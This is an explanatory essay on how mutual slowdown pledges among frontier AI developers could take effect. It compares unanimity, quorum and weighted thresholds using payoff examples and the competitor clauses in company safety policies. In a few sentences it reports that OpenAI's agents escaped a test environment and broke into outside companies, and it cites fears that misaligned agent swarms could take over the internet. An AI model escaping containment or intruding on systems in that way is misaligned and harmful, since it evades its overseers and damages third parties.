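# When a Mutual Pledge Among Frontier AI Developers Should Take Effect: Unanimity, Quorums and Weighted Thresholds

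## What an activation condition is and why rival AI developers want one

A reciprocal commitment is a party's promise to give up some advantage provided that its rivals do the same. For frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are at or near the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this could mean training the next model more slowly, testing it for longer before release, or limiting how far AI systems take over the work of designing their own successors. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said that development should slow down, and more than a thousand employees signed a statement about the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. A mutual pledge is the obvious way to address that pressure, and its drafters must decide when it should start to bind.

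An activation condition states what must happen before a signed pledge becomes binding. For example, the owner of a flat might sign an agreement to pay toward a new roof but owe nothing until every other owner in the building has signed too. Economists who study treaties call the same device a minimum participation rule, a clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries, or large enough ones, have joined.

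An activation condition depends on who has joined a pledge. Many safety promises contain a different kind of condition, which depends on what a model can do. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's safety policies define a "critical" level of risk, and that the company has promised to stop development if it reaches that level and to resume only with stronger controls in place. That promise depends on OpenAI's own models, whether or not any rival signs a pledge. One agreement could contain both kinds of condition.

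Conditions about who has joined come in three main kinds. A unanimity rule requires a signature from every developer on a named list. A quorum requires a set number of signatures from any of the developers, say three out of five. A weighted threshold requires the signers to together hold a set share of some quantity, such as revenue or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). If five developers were all the same size, a threshold of 60% of compute would be equivalent to a quorum of three. Real developers differ in size, so three small ones could meet a quorum while most frontier development continued outside the pledge. A pledge's coverage is the share of frontier development that its signers carry out. A pledge can also have no condition and bind each developer from the day it signs.

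### Five developers and a costly promise

In a hypothetical example, five identical developers, A to E, each decide whether to take part in some form of restraint. A developer that takes part loses 3 through delayed products and lost customers. Each participant also makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to each of the five developers, whether or not they take part. With *k* participants, each participant therefore gets *k* − 3 and each outsider gets *k*.

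| Participants | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

If A acts alone, it gives up 3, gets 1 back and ends at −2, while its four rivals gain 1 each without acting. If all five act, each ends at +2, which everyone prefers to the zero they get when nobody acts. But they will not reach that outcome if each decides separately. Suppose *j* of A's four rivals act. A gets *j* if it doesn't act and (*j* + 1) − 3 = *j* − 2 if it does, so not acting is better by 2 whatever *j* is. The same is true for the other four, so nobody acts and the group forgoes a total gain of 10.

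Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but if all defect, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the label to the AI industry, on the grounds that AI may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

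If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a chief executive cannot sincerely say "we would slow down if the others did." If B, C, D and E had already slowed for good, A would get 4 by racing on and 2 by joining them, so A would race on. A can sincerely offer only to sign a pledge that binds A if it binds the others as well.

An activation condition turns that offer into a rule. Suppose the pledge is "binding once all five have signed" and the other four have signed. If A refuses, it gets 0, because the pledge binds no one and A no longer benefits from its rivals' restraint. If A signs, it gets 2. A now has a reason to sign, although its costs and its view of its rivals have not changed.

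### The two fears

Developers hesitate to sign partly because they could hold back and lose ground if the pledge fails. If A and B hold back at once, hoping that the rest will follow, and nobody does, each ends at −1. The loss may also be permanent, since customers who left during the delay might not come back. An activation condition addresses this fear because nobody has to hold back until enough developers have signed. The threshold must still be high enough for the signers to benefit. In the example, a pledge that took effect with two signers would commit both to a loss, three signers would break even, and only with a fourth would they come out ahead.

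Developers also fear a free rider, a party that stays out, keeps racing and benefits from the safety that the signers' restraint provides. If A to D join the pledge and E does not, the signers get 1 each and E gets 4. The signers still do better than the zero they would get with no pledge at all, but they compete with E for customers and investors, and E can overtake them while they hold back.

A condition removes this second fear only if the pledge cannot take effect without E, which makes E pivotal. But a pivotal developer can also become a holdout, withholding its signature to block the pledge or extract a concession. Lowering the threshold gives holdouts less power but makes room for free riders. Much of the argument over which rule to choose is about how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

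### What the numbers leave out

Unlike these five developers, real ones differ from each other. A company with half of the world's frontier compute would improve safety far more by holding back than one with a twentieth, and it might give up far more revenue. Restraint also tends to preserve the developers' current ranking, which suits the leader better than the company in fourth place.

The example also has no prize for winning. When E stays out, each of the others loses only the 1 that E would have added. Suppose instead that E also takes business worth 2 from each of the four signers. Each signer's payoff falls from 1 to −1, so a four-member pledge is now worse for them than no pledge, while E's payoff rises from 4 to 12. Anyone who thinks that the first company to reach some level of capability will take most of the market, or gain a decisive strategic lead, should expect the fear of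 free riders to dominate.

Another simplification, which works the other way, is that safety adds up evenly, one unit per participant. If the danger comes mainly from whichever developer is the most reckless, the first four participants may add little safety and the fifth a great deal. Suppose the first four still add 1 each, but the fifth adds 4. With all five inside, each gets 8 − 3 = 5, while a lone outsider would get 4. Each developer now does better by joining the other four than by free riding on them, and the executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" is telling the truth. Such developers lack confidence that the rest will join, and a pledge with an activation condition supplies it. Which version is closer to frontier AI depends on how much harm a single unrestrained developer could do, which is disputed.

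The example also assumes that developers that sign keep their promises, and that the five include every developer that matters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has conceded that the second assumption fails for a pledge among American companies, which would leave out Chinese projects. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his view that US companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because beyond that the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

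### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A week later employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to Nolan, it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Its central complaint is that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that would come from automating AI research. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

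They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, with a third party's support when the time came, rather than a pause itself. In Nolan's view, they appealed to government because no company can credibly slow down alone, so the labs want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Applying the rules to every company at the same time is the beginning of an activation condition, but the statement contains no threshold and commits no company to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment beside his signature, saying he wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

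The heads of rival companies followed on 12 September, within nine hours of one another. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace the frontier. His plan ranges from steps Anthropic would take alone to agreements with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, replied that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in the early afternoon. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in the evening that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Berkowitz's account of the day includes nobody from Meta. Berkowitz also noted that it was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" means.

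Each of these companies could have slowed down on its own at any time. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) named competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Donald Trump as obstacles to a coordinated effort. It presented competition as the reason the industry's proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would expose their proposals as a bid for regulatory capture (rules that serve the companies they regulate) or an election-season ploy.

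The example suggests that this dare is a poor test of sincerity. Two developers that act without the other three get −1 each, so a company that wants all five to slow would decline, as would a company that never meant to slow. Signing a conditional pledge would be better evidence, as long as rivals could realistically meet the condition. A company with no intention of slowing could safely promise to do so once every laboratory on earth has signed.

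The companies did sign something together on 29 September, at the White House. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI) carries the signatures of Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

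- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

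The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the four commitments concern each company's oversight of its own models. For outside supervision, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

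As reported, the Accord has no activation condition. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the wording in detail and includes no minimum number of signers, no required share of the industry and no starting date. The companies say they are committed to the controls whether or not a law ever requires them, and no company's duties depend on what the other five do.

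A likely reason is that the promises demand much less of a developer than a slowdown would. If a developer in the example lost only one half by taking part, instead of 3, it would end at +½ even when acting alone, so it would not need anyone else to sign. Audits and board committees are plausibly closer to that case than to the original one. So is the commitment Anthropic had already made by itself earlier in September, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

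None of the Accord's four commitments limits the pace of development, and such a limit is what would impose the cost of 3. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". He said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

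## Conditional clauses that AI developers have already written

The Accord's signers owe the same duties whatever the other signers do. Some of these companies have also made promises that depend on their rivals, in safety policies that each company writes for itself and no rival signs. The trigger is something a rival does or builds, and the company that made the promise decides whether it has happened.

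The most detailed set of conditional clauses is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", describes three scenarios and what Anthropic promises in each.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

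The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Among the five developers, A holds back because B to E are too far behind to overtake it. A also loses less by holding back at such a time, because much of the cost of 3 comes from losing customers to rivals, and A has no close rival.

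The clause "Competitors have strong safety measures" comes closer to an activation condition. It applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have developed a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can each make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can assess, and will delay development and deployment until it can do so.

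The word "all" makes this condition resemble a unanimity rule, but without a fixed list of companies. A company counts once it approaches the capability threshold. If B is the only rival near the threshold, B's conduct alone decides whether Anthropic has a duty. If C then approaches it with poor safeguards, the condition fails, even though B has changed nothing. C's size doesn't matter, so a company with a twentieth of the world's frontier compute could cancel the duty as easily as one with half, if it was close to building such a model.

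The third scenario, "General upleveling", applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that even one competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard than its own, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise any delay. The scenario is easy to trigger because Anthropic promises little, which resembles the case in which taking part costs a developer one half instead of 3.

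The two scenarios that can require delay leave a large gap. One applies only if every rival is far behind, and the other only if every close rival is careful. Suppose developers A, B and C are all about to build highly capable models, and B is careful but C is not. Neither scenario applies to A, although this is the kind of race that a mutual pledge is meant to restrain. Anthropic says in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios do not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

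### What "highly capable" means

"Highly capable" is the only term in the appendix with a footnote, which refers to a definition elsewhere in the policy. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research and development. That threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

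For the acceleration test, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

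The policy has no comparable definition of "competitor", "soon", "clear evidence" or "significant lead", the terms that determine which rivals count and how much Anthropic must know about them.

The capability half of the condition became relevant on 10 November, when Anthropic amended its stock market prospectus to state that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the acceleration test concerns a trend across models. But the scenarios in Appendix A require a highly capable *model*, built or imminent, and the filing does not identify which future models Anthropic has in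 mind or when it expects them. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause does not require either scenario to apply; Anthropic added a clarification in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A pause in general release is also narrower than the delay in Appendix A, which covers development too.

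### Why Anthropic stopped promising restraint unconditionally

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stronger public commitment, restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two sets of measures. Anthropic will carry out the first set whatever its rivals do. The second, more demanding set contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Appendix A specifies when Anthropic will hold itself to something like the standard it recommends for the industry.

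Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others trained and released models without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

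This argument goes further than the five-developer example, in which A's lone restraint is bad for A but makes everyone else 1 better off. Anthropic argues that lone restraint could leave the world less safe, so the others would lose too. That holds only if having Anthropic at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add, which is a convenient belief for a company that wants to stay there. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organization, nevertheless accept that the problem is real, and add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company with this view should be pressing harder for regulation.

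Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a fuller defense in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of its models reaching the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by limiting their use so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought pausing might be right if the rest of the industry were certain to do the same, but he did not find that plausible. He also doubted that a lone pause would prompt governments to act. He argued that there could be a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high, and that a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm.

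Karnofsky, the main architect of Appendix A, wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". So he did not expect rivals to join in a slowdown, and he did not design the policy to bring one about. Seven months later, the heads of four rival companies endorsed slower development on the same day. Their statements weaken the case for his pessimism, though none of the statements bound a company to anything.

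### Switching a duty on and switching it off

Anthropic's earlier promise also had a condition, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes the wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in arguing to the US government for regulation.

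OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its promise to stop at a "critical" level of risk. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements. It attached four safeguards to this power:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed;
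- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

The last of these prevents OpenAI from undercutting the careless rival. It still lets that rival's standard determine how far OpenAI may descend.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This "stop and assist" clause complements Anthropic's lead scenario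 because it restrains a follower, while Anthropic's restrains a leader. If developer A led under Anthropic's clause and developer B followed under OpenAI's, A would slow down and B would not overtake it, provided that B judged A careful enough to deserve help.

| Clause | Trigger | What the company does | Effect on its duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | No rival is close to a highly capable model | Delays until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead | Switches on |
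| Anthropic, competitors with strong safety measures | Every rival that is close can argue that risk is contained | Matches them, delaying if necessary | Switches on |
| Anthropic, general upleveling | One rival has a better and affordable safeguard | Makes a significant effort to match it | Switches on |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful project is close to AGI first | Stops competing and assists | Switches on |
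| Anthropic's former exception, 2024 | One rival reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Switches off |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | One rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own requirements | Switches off |

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a position close to Anthropic's present one. It presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether similar organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had no such explicit condition, but competitors could still affect its obligations. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model doesn't meet that description if a competitor's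 product already enables the same scenario.

Two clauses can rest on the same condition and still lead to opposite results if one switches a duty on and the other switches it off. Suppose each of the five developers promises to hold back once it has strong evidence that the other four are holding back. Nobody is holding back at the start, so no promise takes effect and everyone stays at 0. If each instead promises to hold back until it confirms that one of the others is not, all five start out restrained and each gets 2 until someone defects. Both promises make a developer's restraint conditional on that of all the others, but only the second requires it to hold back before it has evidence of what they are doing.

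A promise that switches off when rivals race has its own danger. If A alone makes one, it gets −2 while it gathers proof that its rivals are racing. If all five make one, E can race and get 4 until the others notice. Once they race too, E gets 0, which is worse than the 2 it had before it defected. That prospect deters E only if the others would detect its defection quickly.

Williams and Freund describe the February rewrite as a reversal of this kind. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not keep up. It now starts lower and will adopt stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were particularly concerned at first about the loss of the pause commitment, though less than other critics were, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

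A mutual pledge avoids the deadlock in a different way, because signatures trigger it. A developer that signs takes on no obligations until enough others have signed, whereas under Anthropic's clause about careful competitors, one developer must first put in place the safeguards that the others are waiting to see. But the existing clauses offer little help in setting the threshold. None of Anthropic's or OpenAI's clauses lists developers by name or specifies a minimum number of them or a share of the frontier. They refer to "all" relevant competitors, to "another" developer or to "a" project. The only figures in OpenAI's charter clause are the odds of success and the two-year horizon.

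### The company judges its own trigger

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The officer also interprets the policy's terms. The board can change the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board's members. Williams and Freund complain that, because the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

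Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they could rewrite the policy if they did not. He said that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed itself. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such commitments had always discussed escape clauses and had presented regulation, not voluntary pauses, as the route to safety. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said that other Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz writes that "if your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." By that standard, Appendix A improves on the exception it replaced.

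The definition of "highly capable" shows how much control the author of a clause has. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. The July version ruled out a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, so the revisions are poor evidence of evasion. But the date was open to dispute. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from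 the company's private figures. Most researchers involved on both sides leaned toward thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

Anthropic partly concedes the complaint. It warns in Appendix A that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It hopes that careful rivals will invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can follow, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

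Rivals have reasons to withhold the evidence needed for these judgments. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If OpenAI and Google are equally guarded, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that every close competitor is safe, so the two promises that could require it to delay will seldom take effect.

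## The case for requiring every named developer to sign

Under a unanimity rule, the pledge binds no one until every developer on a named list has signed. The main reason for such a rule is that a single developer that keeps going can cancel most of the delay created by the others' restraint. Suppose that developers A to D pause for a year and E, which is four months behind them, does not. E reaches their level after four months and, if it keeps up its pace, is eight months ahead when the year ends. The four companies' year-long pause has then delayed frontier development by only four months and left E in the lead.

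A four-month gap is realistic. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge by individual researchers. A commenter on the proposal compared labs on the ECI, an index of model capability. OpenAI's best model scored 160, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154, and the leaders were gaining about 13.6 points a year. The commenter considered Meta and xAI untrustworthy, estimated that such labs were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part.

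Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as intended. Four months is much less time than that.

A single racing developer is also more worrying if its mistakes can hurt everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that escaped at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. If they are right, caution at four companies cannot offset the danger from a fifth that races at full speed.

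The argument is weaker for developers that are far behind. If E trailed by two years, the others could pause for one year and still be ahead. E might also slow down on its own once competition eased. So the case for unanimity covers only developers close enough to the frontier to overtake the signers. Which developers are that close is a separate dispute.

### What each developer gains by signing

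The table shows A's payoff in the five-developer example, depending on how many of the other four have signed. If the pledge has no condition, each developer must hold back as soon as it signs, whereas under the unanimity rule no developer holds back until all five have signed.

| Others who have signed | No condition: A signs | No condition: A refuses | Unanimity: A signs | Unanimity: A refuses |
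|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Without a condition, A always does better by refusing. Under the unanimity rule, signing never leaves A worse off, because A isn't bound if any other developer refuses. Once the other four have signed, A's decision determines whether the pledge takes effect, and A gets 2 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The same is true of B, C, D and E. Nobody can free-ride, since the pledge binds either all five or none.

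A complete pledge also produces the largest total gain possible in this example. Each developer loses 3 by restraining itself, but its restraint is worth 1 to each of the five, itself included, so it adds 5 − 3 = 2 to the group's total. All five together add 10, and leaving one out lowers the total by 2.

The advantage of a complete pledge over a smaller one grows if the outsider does more damage. A four-member pledge can leave its signers worse off than no pledge if E takes enough business from them. In the variant where the fifth participant adds 4 to everyone's safety instead of 1, a four-member pledge is worth 8 in total and a complete pledge is worth 25.

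Restraint may also cost a developer less when every rival slows down too, because customers have less reason to leave. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If lost customers account for 1 of the 3 units of cost, a complete pledge leaves each signer with a net gain of 3 instead of 2.

The zeros in the table show a weakness, however. If A is sure that D will refuse, it neither gains nor loses by signing, so even a small drawback could deter it. Suppose that lawyers' fees and awkward questions from investors reduce A's payoff by 0.1. Since A gains 2 if everyone signs, and 5% of 2 is 0.1, it should sign only if it sees more than a 5% chance that the other four will all do so. That threshold is low, but a company that expects another developer to refuse outright will still not sign.

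The drafters must also decide what happens if a developer leaves after the pledge takes effect. If the others stay bound, E can sign, wait for the pledge to take effect, then withdraw and get a payoff of 4. A unanimity rule therefore works best if the pledge lapses for everyone when one developer leaves. E's payoff then falls back to 0 once the others resume, so E gains from leaving only until they do.

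### Who has offered to slow down if everyone else does

Zach Stein-Perlman recommended this kind of promise on AI Lab Watch, his site about AI companies' safety practices. He recommended it for actions that would be good if all frontier labs took them but "costly and ineffective" for one lab alone. He wrote that a lab should commit to act if it gets assurance that all other frontier labs will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation makes the offer harder to fake, because rivals know what they would have to provide. His wording also allows assurance about what rivals *will* do, which labs could give one another by signing together.

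Among chief executives, Demis Hassabis has come closest to endorsing the condition. Asked on a panel at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought that only the signers would stop, and that a pause needed the whole world, including China. Amodei also said at Davos that he would prefer a slower pace, but he thought it very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

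Anthropic went further as a company on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, a post about AI systems that could design their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its frontier rivals did so too and outsiders could verify it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took this to mean that Anthropic was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same.

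That reading is a little generous, since "expect" is a forecast, not a promise. Anthropic also made the forecast depend on verification systems that do not yet exist. In a passage reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, it says these systems would have to show that developers around the world had really slowed or stopped, and that no bad actor could use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. The post may not require every developer to take part, either. In a line quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Several labs could meet that description while another stayed out.

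Amodei has since narrowed the offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wanted to slow it down and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His September plan doesn't wait for the whole world either, since its second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries and agreement with authoritarian governments is a separate third step. Altman and Musk endorsed his call to pace the frontier, but in the posts Berkowitz quotes, neither says what his company would do if everyone else slowed down.

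The protest group Stop the AI Race planned rallies in March outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its only demand was that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other lab does the same" (SFist, 2026). The group cited Hassabis's answer at Davos as evidence that the demand was reasonable, and said it had also been the main request of a protest at Google DeepMind the previous September.

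The wording had become stricter by July. Michael Trazzi, an organizer of a march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described the condition as every other major AI company "(and China)" doing the same. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined a march that month, quoted a version in which every other major lab in the world must "credibly" do so. Sloan admired the demand because it was a real objective that companies could conceivably meet. But each added condition makes the promise less likely to take effect, and therefore less risky for a company to make.

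Critics doubt that the companies mean it. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said of Anthropic's June post that the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and linked the post to the coming stock market listing. Anthropic's conduct since then might seem to support him. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

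But a sincere developer would also race until every named developer had signed, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic refused to sign a pledge that all its rivals had signed, or did nothing to make one possible. Its record on the second point is fairly good, since it has let in outside evaluators and says its research institute will help build verification systems.

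### A pledge by researchers at seven labs

The May 2026 proposal would apply a unanimity rule to researchers instead of companies. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab had signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could keep the promise by taking a vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and doing only safety research.

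The plan for AI was partly inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt work on "mirror life", a line of synthetic biology that they had pioneered and come to see as potentially catastrophic. Organizers would first survey lab employees to learn which version of the pledge they would sign, if any, and what stood in their way. If enough employees found some version acceptable, the organizers would build a secure website to collect signatures.

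Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. In the meantime it would publish a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The public could then see how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and signers could see when the walkout was near and prepare. Anyone who left a lab would have to withdraw the signature they gave there.

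The condition requires all seven labs to take part, with at least *N* signers at each. If *N* is 100, the walkout begins once every lab has 100 signers, or 700 in total. It does not begin if six labs have 300 signers each and the seventh has 99, even though 1,899 people have signed. The rule prevents researchers at one lab from walking out while a rival keeps working at full strength. It also means that a shortage at one lab blocks the walkout, however many people sign elsewhere. Because the totals are shown without the labs' names, signers could see that one lab was short but not which one.

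Secrecy matters because an employee whose name leaks could lose a job, while a company loses little by adding its name to an incomplete list. Many researchers at American firms also depend on work visas, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. The author had no complete solution for keeping names secret, and thought there was probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

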